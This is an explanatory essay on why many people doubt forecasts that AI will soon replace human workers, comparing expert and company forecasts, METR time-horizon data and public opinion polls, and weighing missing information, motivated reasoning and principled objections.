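# Why many people doubt that AI will soon replace human workers: missing information, motives or good arguments

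## What is being predicted, and what it means to doubt it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect. The best timelines give probabilities by year. Some timelines from 2026 predict that AI could do all white-collar work within a year or two. Polls have found that many people do not believe such forecasts, and commentators disagree about why. Some attribute the disbelief to missing information or to denial (the hostile label is "AI denialism"), while others say the doubters have good arguments.

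The question is difficult partly because forecasters use the same words for different events. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or beats people across most mental work, but forecasters differ on exactly what qualifies. Human-replacing AI is AI that can do most paid human work at a competitive cost and that employers actually use in place of people. An AGI could exist for years without meeting this second definition.

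### Fast forecasts and slow ones

The best-known forecasts of fast AI progress come from people who run AI companies. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* (late 2025) collects several. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. Elon Musk had predicted an AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. By early 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), Musk had moved his forecast to the end of 2026, Amodei still thought 2027 possible, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave roughly a 50% chance by 2030. These forecasts are loosely worded. "Almost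 all things" may or may not include manual work such as plumbing, and none of the quotations includes a test for whether the prediction has come true.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, makes more exact predictions. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, exists roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. All the forecasters expect it will probably arrive during 2027. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The forecasters give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

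Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In its August update, the AI Futures Project had already said that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments or the companies to slow development can therefore accept all these numbers and still expect a later date.

The group's dates have moved a good deal within the year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward its medians (the dates by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened) for AI that takes over software engineering at an AI company. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The largest single cause was a study in which METR, a nonprofit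 that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative.

The main slow forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically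 useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

An 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and an even chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives at all combine to about 40% by 2050. The experts' lower quartile was 2039, which by the same rough arithmetic gives about 20% by that year. A footnote in the same article sets a higher bar for AGI, describing it as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks rather than the 90th percentile. The panel answered six months before METR's findings about Anthropic came out.

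The way FRI asks its questions also affects what the experts appear to believe. Gizmodo reported that in 2025 the panel gave a 23% chance to a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days and develops new cures for cancer. That seems inconsistent with a chance of about 20% for AGI by 2039. The two figures come from different surveys, which may average the answers differently, but the question format probably explains some of the discrepancy too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* points out that respondents had only three scenarios to choose from. A panellist who found all three too fast still had to assign the probability to one or more of them.

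The forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, falls between the extremes. In February 2026, its users gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The definition they used includes some robotics but does not require AI to carry out long projects on its own.

### Sceptical of which forecast?

Timeline scepticism means giving a low probability to human-replacing AI arriving by the date a particular forecaster names, so a person can be sceptical of one forecast and accept another. Someone who expects it around 2050 doubts the forecasts of Amodei, Altman and Musk but agrees with the median expert on FRI's panel. Calling that person a denier would mean calling about half of the experts deniers too.

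The same thing happens among people who follow the subject daily. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance, but he also thinks it is a clear mistake to give superintelligence that year no meaningful chance. He is a sceptic compared with Lifland and colleagues, though most of FRI's panel would find him alarming.

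A forecast that agrees with the median expert can still be wrong. Gizmodo notes that in 2022 FRI's experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and its superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system reached that standard in July 2025. The experts are a reasonable baseline, but in this case they expected progress to be slower than it was.

A single year is also a poor summary of a forecaster's beliefs. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025), the scenario that made the AI Futures Project famous, to clarify that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later. Readers at the time who thought they disagreed with the forecast because they put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 below 50% in fact agreed with it.

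### Ability and replacement

A forecast that AI will replace workers combines two claims, that machines will be able to do the work and that employers will then use them instead of people. The probabilities multiply, so someone who sees a 60% chance that machines will have the ability by 2035, and a 30% chance that, if so, employers will have replaced most workers by then, gives replacement by 2035 an 18% chance. That person can sound like a believer when discussing what machines will be able to do and like a sceptic when discussing whether employers will replace people with them.

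Surveyed AI researchers seem to distinguish between AI being able to do every task and AI automating every job, though perhaps not on purpose. 80,000 Hours describes a 2023 survey of thousands of them in which the median answer gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047, but only a 20% chance that it would automate all occupations by 2079. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* cites an expert survey that gave 2116 as the 50% date for the automation of all human jobs. 80,000 Hours finds the gap puzzling, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and suggests that respondents either expected some jobs, such as priest, to stay human even if AI could do them, or did not think very hard. Both explanations could be true of different respondents. The gap is too large to ignore, but it is weak evidence for any particular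 theory of how work will change.

Even Kokotajlo does not assume that AI will replace people in every job it can do. In an interview that the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, he said that no job was technically safe, but that jobs with legal protection, such as judging, and jobs where people want a human, such as caring, might survive. Cost could also prevent replacement. Under FRI's definition, a system that costs five times as much as the worker would count as AGI, but few employers would buy it to save on wages.

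Doubts about AI's ability often depend on a measurement called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI system is expected to complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the system takes.

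When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, the best systems had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. FRI notes that by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes at the stricter 80% rate. The growth is real, but the original tasks all came from software engineering and research, a limit METR itself noted in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

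In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress continued where a computer can check the answer but lagged where the work needs judgement; when models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of them useful. The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the tasks AI can manage in real research work are far shorter than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. He may be wrong, but he bases his argument on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally.

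### Kinds of doubt

Opposition to AI, meaning not wanting it built or used, is separate from scepticism about how soon it will arrive. Lifland and colleagues predict some of the earliest dates, yet they call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. Someone can also want AI to take over dull work as soon as possible and still expect that to take fifty years.

People who doubt the dates have different reasons. Four invented speakers can represent the main ones, and all four say, "AI is not going to replace most workers by 2030."

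Ingrid last tried a chatbot in early 2023. It made up a reference, and she has not used one since. Her doubt is a case of incomplete information if she lacks available evidence that would change her forecast without changing how she reasons. If she spent a week with a current system, was impressed, and still said "not by 2030", then she had lacked information, but that was not the cause of her doubt.

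Rafael is an engineer who uses the newest systems every day. He thinks that current training methods work where success is easy to check but will not produce the judgement that most senior jobs need. His objection is principled, meaning that he can state it, it bears on whether the forecast is true, and it still stands once he knows the relevant evidence. He can also name his crux, the question whose answer would change his forecast, which is whether AI systems will begin to design tests that METR's staff want to use.

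Denise does not trust the companies. She says they need investors and would talk this way whether or not the technology was close. This is a principled, source-based objection, meaning that she doubts the reliability of the people making the forecast rather than its content. It weakens any claim that rests on a company's word but does much less to weaken a result that an outsider can reproduce.

Martin is a translator who finds it unbearable to think that AI will soon replace human workers. When the subject comes up, he says it will never happen and talks about something else. If he believes this because he wants it to be true, or because it suits his group, he is engaging in motivated reasoning. His distress alone does not show that he is, since plenty of people find the prospect unbearable and expect it anyway.

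One person can have several of these reasons for doubt at once. Martin might also have last used a chatbot in 2023, distrust the companies, and sensibly argue that a hospital needs a person to be responsible for the translation of a consent form. He may have looked for that argument because he was frightened. His fear would explain why he has the argument, but it would not be evidence about whether hospitals will keep their translators. Giving him the missing information might change his forecast a little, a lot or not at all, depending on how much it rests on his other reasons.

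Calling someone uninformed is also different from calling them wrong, since it concerns the evidence they have and not whether their forecast is correct. Ingrid's reasons are three years out of date, but if progress stalls she will still have been right about 2030. Kokotajlo is about as well informed as an outsider can be. By November 2026, on his group's reading of METR's report, AI was speeding up progress by an amount that his own model had given less than a 4% chance in August. If that reading is correct, he was informed but wrong, and his forecast was too slow. It is also unfair to call people uninformed for lacking the evidence that Anthropic redacted, because incomplete information, as defined here, covers only evidence that a person could get.

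Denise's position shows how two people can know the same facts and still disagree. Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Denise gives some AI milestone a 20% chance, which is odds of one to four, and then hears a company researcher say that it is close. If she thinks researchers would say so almost as often when it was not close, the ratio might be 1.2, and her 20% becomes 23%. Someone who also starts at 20% but trusts the researchers more might use a ratio of 3 and get 43%.

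The AI Futures Project reasons this way in its April update. It says that if nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate their own software engineering by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it would not happen, so the fact that some of them do think so must be some evidence that it will, though far from conclusive. Denise could accept this logic and still insist on 1.2. She and Kokotajlo would then disagree about how people in AI companies talk when a breakthrough is not near, and using the latest chatbot for a week would not settle that.

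## What the public believes about when AI will arrive

Surveys only partly support the claim that the public doubts fast AI forecasts, though people who debate the reasons for this doubt usually assume it exists. Americans have sometimes given earlier dates than experts and sometimes later ones, and rewording a question can shift the majority from doubt to belief.

### Surveys that asked for dates

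Four surveys asked ordinary people when some form of advanced AI would arrive. GovAI, an AI governance research group, surveyed 2,000 Americans in about 2018 and reported their forecasts in *High-level machine intelligence*. The Sentience Institute, which tracks American attitudes to AI, asked for dates in its 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed members of the public, as well as its experts and superforecasters, in April and May 2026.

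| Survey | What respondents had to date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, about 2018 | Machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human | Median: 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038, 88% by 2068 |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, with no definitions | Medians: 2, 5 and 5 years |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | Computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | 72% never, 13% within 10 years |
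| FRI, 2026 | AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert 8 hours | Median: 2037 |

The typical American in 2018 made a bold forecast, according to GovAI's figures, giving AI a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. That falls inside the 35–65% range that the AI Futures Project's forecasters now give for AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028, although GovAI set an easier standard. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance by 2061. GovAI doubted that definitions explained the gap, because a pilot survey with another definition had also produced early dates. But both definitions set the bar at an average person, while the researchers were asked about machines that beat all humans at all tasks, so the difference in definitions could still explain the gap. Some respondents may also have written 50% because they had no idea, though the rise to 88%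 by 2068 suggests that most of them did think about the date.

The AIMS medians are harder to interpret. They imply that Americans in 2023 expected AGI by 2025 and human-level AI three years later. AGI is usually defined as roughly human-level AI, so many respondents must have understood "general" in some other way, perhaps as a chatbot that can discuss any subject. The Sentience Institute deliberately left the terms undefined to record how people understood them. The result is good evidence that Americans expected something soon, but it doesn't show clearly what they expected.

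The Swedish survey seems to show the opposite, since nearly three-quarters of respondents said AI would never do all types of jobs as well as humans. According to the paper's abstract, the public projected AGI "beyond 20 years", but only 5% of respondents chose "more than 20 years". Among the 28% who expected such AI at all, the most common answer was 6–10 years and the median fell in the 11–15 year range, or about 2035 to 2039. Most of the doubters therefore rejected the possibility altogether rather than predicting a late date.

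"All types of jobs" is also a very strict standard. The only choices were "will" and "will not", so a respondent who thought AI would do 95% of jobs had to choose "will not". Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that their wording is similar to that of the question on which AI researchers' forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116.

Other answers in the same survey look much less sceptical. About 41% of the Swedes expected AI to cause a very large increase in unemployment, and 28% expected this within ten years, more than twice the share who expected AI to do every job by then. When respondents were grouped by the pattern of their answers to the five questions other than the one about jobs, only 11% fell into a group that expected little from AI, good or bad. Most Swedes who said AI would "never" do every job therefore expected it to change society in other ways. But only a quarter of the people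 invited took part, and those interested in AI may have been more willing to answer.

FRI's question is the most exact of the four, and the public expected slower progress than the specialists did. The median expert expected AI to handle 8-hour software tasks by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, compared with 2037 for the public. But the three groups almost agreed about the near future. The public expected the longest time horizon at the 80% success rate to be 3 hours by the end of 2026, while the experts expected 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5.

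Together, the public's two answers imply slow growth. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, and the public expected that to take more than ten years, or roughly seven years per doubling. The experts' answers imply a doubling every two and a half to three years. While the survey was open, the Mythos preview doubled the record from 1.5 hours to just over 3. The medians for separate questions may not describe any single respondent, and a single jump doesn't establish a trend. Still, the public seems to have had a reasonable idea of where AI would be in eight months and to have expected progress to slow sharply after that.

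The public also expected AI to have a smaller overall impact than superforecasters and experts did. FRI asked respondents to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average was 7.25 for the public, 7.89 for superforecasters and 8.06 for experts. FRI's article doesn't include the public's forecast for AGI.

Americans gave earlier dates than specialists in 2018 and later ones in 2026. This does not show that Americans have become more sceptical, because the experts' dates moved earlier in between and the surveys asked about different things. A person can expect "high-level machine intelligence" within ten years and still guess 2037 for day-long software tasks, because the first phrase is open to many interpretations.

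### Predictions that seem to contradict each other

Poll answers about the future of AI are hard to interpret. Between 23 and 27 October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely each of five predictions was to come true "at some point in the future". Of these adults, 61% thought it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". But 64% thought it likely that AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, and 63% that it will become so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it.

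Since 61% and 63% add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have rated both "never surpass" and "can no longer control" as likely, and the true share could be as high as 61%. At least 25% must have rated both "never surpass" and "any intellectual task" as likely.

These people need not have contradicted themselves. An AI could match humans at every intellectual task without surpassing them at any, though this would be an odd forecast, since computers already calculate far faster than people. People could also lose control of an AI that is no smarter than they are, as they often do with computer viruses. The phrase "so intellectually advanced" makes this reading a little strained, but a respondent answering dozens of questions on topics from AI to Halloween candy may not have weighed the wording.

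"Likely" is also a flexible word. Two predictions that cannot both come true cannot both have a probability above 50%, but someone who uses "somewhat likely" to mean a serious possibility could give each of them 40% and call both somewhat likely. Calling both "very likely" would be much harder to defend, but the published figures leave open the possibility that nobody did, since only 22% chose "very likely" for "never surpass" and 25% for loss of control.

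Another problem with the "never surpass" statement is that it combines two claims. Someone who is sure that AI will keep improving may answer "likely" because of the first half and give little thought to the second. The 61% is therefore weak evidence that most Americans think AI will never surpass human intelligence.

### Agreeing, guessing and not knowing

Respondents called all five predictions likely at similar rates. Besides the three above, 60% thought AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer and 53% thought it would destroy humanity. Similar rates for such different predictions suggest that some respondents were inclined to say "likely" regardless of what they read, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence.

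The AIMS survey gives a rough idea of how much wording affects the answers. When the Sentience Institute asked people whether they supported government regulation that slows AI development, 71% said they did. When it asked whether they opposed such regulation, 37% said they did. The two figures add up to 108%, but they could not exceed 100% if wording had no effect. At least 8% of Americans would therefore apparently agree with either version, which is enough to make a close result uncertain but not to create a majority of 71%.

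Many respondents may also have had no opinion until the pollster asked for one. The classic account of this is the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 essay "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics", which drew on interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave matters such as housing and electric power to private business, people changed sides so often, and with so little pattern, that Converse thought only a minority held a real opinion. The others answered almost as if they were tossing a coin. Such answers are called non-attitudes. They are not lies, and people may feel sincere when giving them.

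AI timelines are a likely subject for non-attitudes, because few people ever need to decide whether AI will surpass human intelligence. The Yahoo/YouGov results list no "not sure" answers for the five AI predictions. Many respondents chose that option where the same poll offered it. For example, 49% were not sure how big a factor money had been in getting two baseball teams to the World Series. If a similar share had no view on superintelligence, the poll would have recorded their uncertainty as predictions.

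When polls about AI let people answer that they are not sure, a substantial minority do. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 16–20% of 5,023 US adults were not sure how AI would affect various human skills. Elon University's *Poll* (2025) found that the public were more likely than experts to say they did not know the answers to such questions. These figures count only people willing to admit they do not know, so non-attitudes are probably more common.

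The best way to measure these beliefs would be Converse's method of asking the same people the same question again. A person who says "never" in March and "within ten years" in September, without having learned anything in between, probably had no settled forecast at either time. But someone with a settled forecast can also change her answer if the question is vague and she thinks of office work the first time and plumbing the second. Asking about a concrete event would help to distinguish the two cases.

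### Worry is not a timeline

Several polls in September and October 2026 found Americans alarmed about AI. In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% said "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, in which most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

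The share of people who fear for humanity's survival depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk (CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). But only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction in an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

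These results are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can be very concerned about it, agree that it could happen, and deny that the risk is high. The answers a poll offers also affect its results. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup (2026) asked about society and let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In that poll, 52% chose that answer and only 39% saw more harm.

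None of these questions measures when people expect anything to happen. How much people worry depends on how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is ever to occur. A parent who expects uncontrollable AI in 2060 has good reason to worry now, while someone who expects AI to replace most workers by 2030 might look forward to it. People who say AI is developing "too fast" are comparing its present speed with the speed they would like, which is not a forecast either.

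Changes in worry are not a reliable sign of changes in timelines either. In May 2023, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 61% of 4,415 adults thought AI could threaten civilization, almost the same as the 62% of voters in October 2026. Yet in between, AI became far more capable and forecasters repeatedly revised their dates. The questions and samples differed, though, and other polls show worry changing. In Gallup's polls, the share who saw more harm than good in AI was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In a later poll, YouGov found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March 2025, but fewer expected it to reduce the number of jobs in their industry. A rise in worry therefore does not show that people expect human-replacing AI sooner.

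FRI's survey separates worry about AI from timelines most clearly, because its panel answered questions about both. Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The public was the most pessimistic group and also expected the slowest progress on software tasks.

Poll questions about jobs come closer to the subject of human-replacing AI, but most of them don't specify a date either. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. In October, the Reuters/Ipsos poll in CNA found that 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers. A person could agree with both statements and still expect AI to eliminate only one job in twenty.

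Fox News (2025) did include a date, asking registered voters in November 2025 how concerned they were that their own jobs would be gone within five years. Only 12% were extremely concerned, while 29% were not concerned at all. The date may partly explain why the 12% is lower than the other polls' figures, but so may the question's focus on people's own jobs rather than everyone's. According to CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI*, 53% of respondents to a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, which gave no date, worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work.

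### Who is sceptical, and how firmly

Hardly any of this evidence is directly about human-replacing AI, and none of these surveys asked the public how likely it is by a given year. But FRI's 2037 figure suggests that the typical member of the public rejects the fastest forecasts, as the median expert does. Someone who thinks AI will need until 2037 to complete day-long software tasks reliably can hardly expect it to take over all white-collar work in 2027. Unlike the experts, the public also doubts that progress will continue at anything like its recent speed.

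Far fewer people firmly believe that AI will never be capable of this. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, only 10% said it was "not likely at all" that AI will one day perform any intellectual task a human can, and another 26% said it was "not very likely". The 72% of Swedes who said "never" were answering a stricter question, which included manual work and didn't offer "probably not" as an answer. Some of them would presumably have chosen a milder answer if they had been offered one.

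People with a technical education do not reliably expect advanced AI sooner than others do. Among GovAI's respondents, the 195 with degrees in computer science or engineering gave an average 48% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, compared with 55% for everyone else. In Sweden, neither education nor gender was significantly related to the dates people gave. Better-educated Swedes were more likely to be in the group that expected mainly good things from AI than in the group that expected little from it, but this does not show that they expected AI sooner. Swedes who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later, though the correlation was weak and covered only people who expected it to happen.

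Younger Americans are the least sceptical about job losses. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 81% of those born between 1997 and 2008 expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Party differences are clearer in people's worries about AI than in their forecasts. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

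In the same Quinnipiac poll, 51% said AI was advancing faster than they had expected. This gives them a reason to predict an earlier arrival, although the poll does not show whether they did.

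## Incomplete information as an explanation

Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, told 80,000 Hours that 95% of Americans had heard or read at least a little about AI, and that 36% thought people were making too little of it. If missing information explains doubts about AI timelines, the doubters must lack something more specific than basic awareness of AI.

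### What a doubter may lack

Ingrid, the invented sceptic who last used a chatbot in early 2023, has no experience of current systems. If most doubt comes from gaps in knowledge like hers, it should be most common among people who don't use AI or use only old versions. We would also expect sceptics to complain about mistakes that newer systems no longer make, and to change their forecasts after a week of using a good system.

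Someone can use the best AI system every day and still not know what it does in other people's jobs. A translator sees how it handles contracts but has no reason to watch it repair a database. If this lack of information explains people's doubts, forecasts should differ more by occupation than by how much people use AI, and watching a programmer work with AI for an afternoon should change the translator's forecast more than another month of translating with it.

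People can also know what AI can do today but know little about how fast it is changing. They would be expected to describe the present accurately but predict slow progress. The public's answers to FRI seem to fit this pattern, since their forecasts nearly matched the experts' for the end of 2026 but were years later for longer software tasks. One impressive demonstration would not correct this, because people need to see several results over time to recognize a trend.

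People may also not know what experts forecast. Learning this would move their views towards those of whichever forecasters they heard about. Someone who says "never" would probably choose an earlier date after hearing the median forecast of FRI's experts, while someone who had read only Amodei and Musk would probably choose a later one. Not knowing expert opinion can therefore lead people to believe that AI will soon replace workers, as well as to doubt it. It may explain why GovAI's respondents in 2018 expected advanced AI to arrive much sooner than AI researchers did.

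### Karpathy's argument

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, posted on X to explain what he saw as a growing gap in people's understanding of AI. He thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point the year before and let it shape their views too much. They had also seen viral videos of its voice mode failing to work out whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted the post, noted that the voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model than many people would guess. When asked, it gives April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, so someone who talks to it in 2026 can come away with an impression of AI that is two years out of date.

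According to Karpathy, someone who spends $200 a month on the best AI system but uses it for searching, writing and advice will still miss the largest gains, which have come in programming, mathematics and research. The first reason he gave is reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a way to tell success from failure. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but nobody has a comparable test for a good letter. His second reason is that businesses pay well for technical work, so AI companies concentrate their staff on improving their systems at it.

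People who use the newest agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) for technical work can therefore watch one reorganise an entire code base in an hour, while other people watch a voice assistant fail a riddle. Karpathy thought both groups had seen something real and were talking past each other.

His argument does not show which group has the better forecast. The programmers have seen the largest gains, but in work where gains came most easily. A programmer who extrapolates from code to nursing also lacks information, about nursing. Someone who knows the best systems may still not expect AGI soon. Karpathy himself put it about ten years away in October 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

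### Who uses which systems

Usage data support Karpathy's premise that few people have seen the best systems at work. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 51% of US adults did not use chatbots and 24% used them daily. It also found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT, but only 6% used Claude, whose coding agent Karpathy singled out. In three surveys in March and April, the research institute Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos found that 3.0% to 4.4% of adults had used Claude in the past week, and some of them will have used only the chatbot.

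Most AI users do not pay for it. YouGov found that 81% of American users were on free or basic versions, 8% had their own premium subscription and 12% used AI through an employer. Epoch AI found in 2026 that about half of adults had used AI in the past week, so the 8% of users with their own premium subscription are roughly 4% of adults. That is close to the 3% of households that CPTV reported pay for AI for personal use.

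About 5% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users paid for it in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had 1.6 million weekly users in February, or about one for every 560 ChatGPT users. The 1.6 million is OpenAI's own figure, reported in *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026).

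More people are getting access to better systems. Paying customers, including businesses, rose from about 6.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users in February to more than 8% in December. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that by then the $20-a-month plan included agents that work without waiting for a prompt and browse the web on their own cloud computers. If people are sceptical because they lack experience with such systems, these subscribers' forecasts should begin to change.

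Whether someone pays for AI is only a rough guide to what they have seen it do. Companies update their free chatbots too, and an employee with an expensive account may use it only to tidy up emails. It is also debatable whether a $200 subscription counts as available evidence for someone who cannot afford it, although anyone can read about what the system does.

Occupation seems to matter as Karpathy would expect. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared 212 members of the public with 76 people who research or develop AI. Fewer than 30% of the public group used any AI at work, while most of the specialists used both chatbots and coding models. The sample came largely from university mailing lists, Reddit and social media, so these percentages do not describe the wider population.

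People who doubt AI because last year's chatbot misled them may be less common than Karpathy's post implies. Pew found that 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT in 2025, so at most about a third could have based their opinion of it on using that year's version or an earlier one. Many of the rest must have formed their impressions from the news, other people's videos or films. Yam noticed how many people mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when Pew asked them to describe AI's risks in their own words, but those films are unlikely to make anyone think AI is too weak to matter.

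These figures show that many people could lack the relevant experience, but not that this explains their doubts, because none of the figures connects the system a person uses with the date that person expects.

### How far old evidence can shift a forecast

Suppose that before using a chatbot, Ingrid thought there was a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, that AI would replace human workers by 2035. Then she tried one, and it made up a reference. She thought this failure was half as likely if AI was on course to replace workers by then as if it was not (a likelihood ratio of 0.5), so her odds halved to one to eight, or about 11%.

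In 2026 a friend could show her a system that finishes several hours of office work without help. Suppose she would consider this four times as likely if AI was on course as if it was not. If she started from 20% and saw only this demonstration, she would reach even odds, or 50%. With both pieces of evidence, her odds would be 0.25 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.5, or one to two, which is a probability of 33%.

The choice between 33% and 50% depends on whether the old failure still matters. Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds information that the other does not. If the made-up reference mattered only as a sign of how capable AI was, a direct test of a current system makes it irrelevant, and she should say 50%. If current systems still make up references, and she thinks employers will not tolerate that, 33% is more reasonable. She could also argue for more than 50%, because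 a failure in 2023 followed by a success in 2026 is evidence of rapid improvement.

So two people who start at 20% and reason in the same way can end up at 11% and 50% because one has seen only the old chatbot and the other only the new system. Missing information explains this kind of disagreement better than other kinds.

Suppose Ingrid watches the demonstration, agrees that it is genuine and still says 11%. Missing information can no longer explain her forecast. She may think the system would have done just as well whether or not AI was about to replace workers. In that case her likelihood ratio is close to 1, and she and her friend disagree about what the evidence means. If she agrees that the ratio is 4 and still says 11%, something other than the evidence is keeping her forecast there.

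She might also move part of the way. Going from 11% to 50% means doubling her odds three times. If she stops at 20%, she has doubled them once, so missing information explains a third of the gap, measured in doublings, between her and someone at 50%.

### How people think chatbots work

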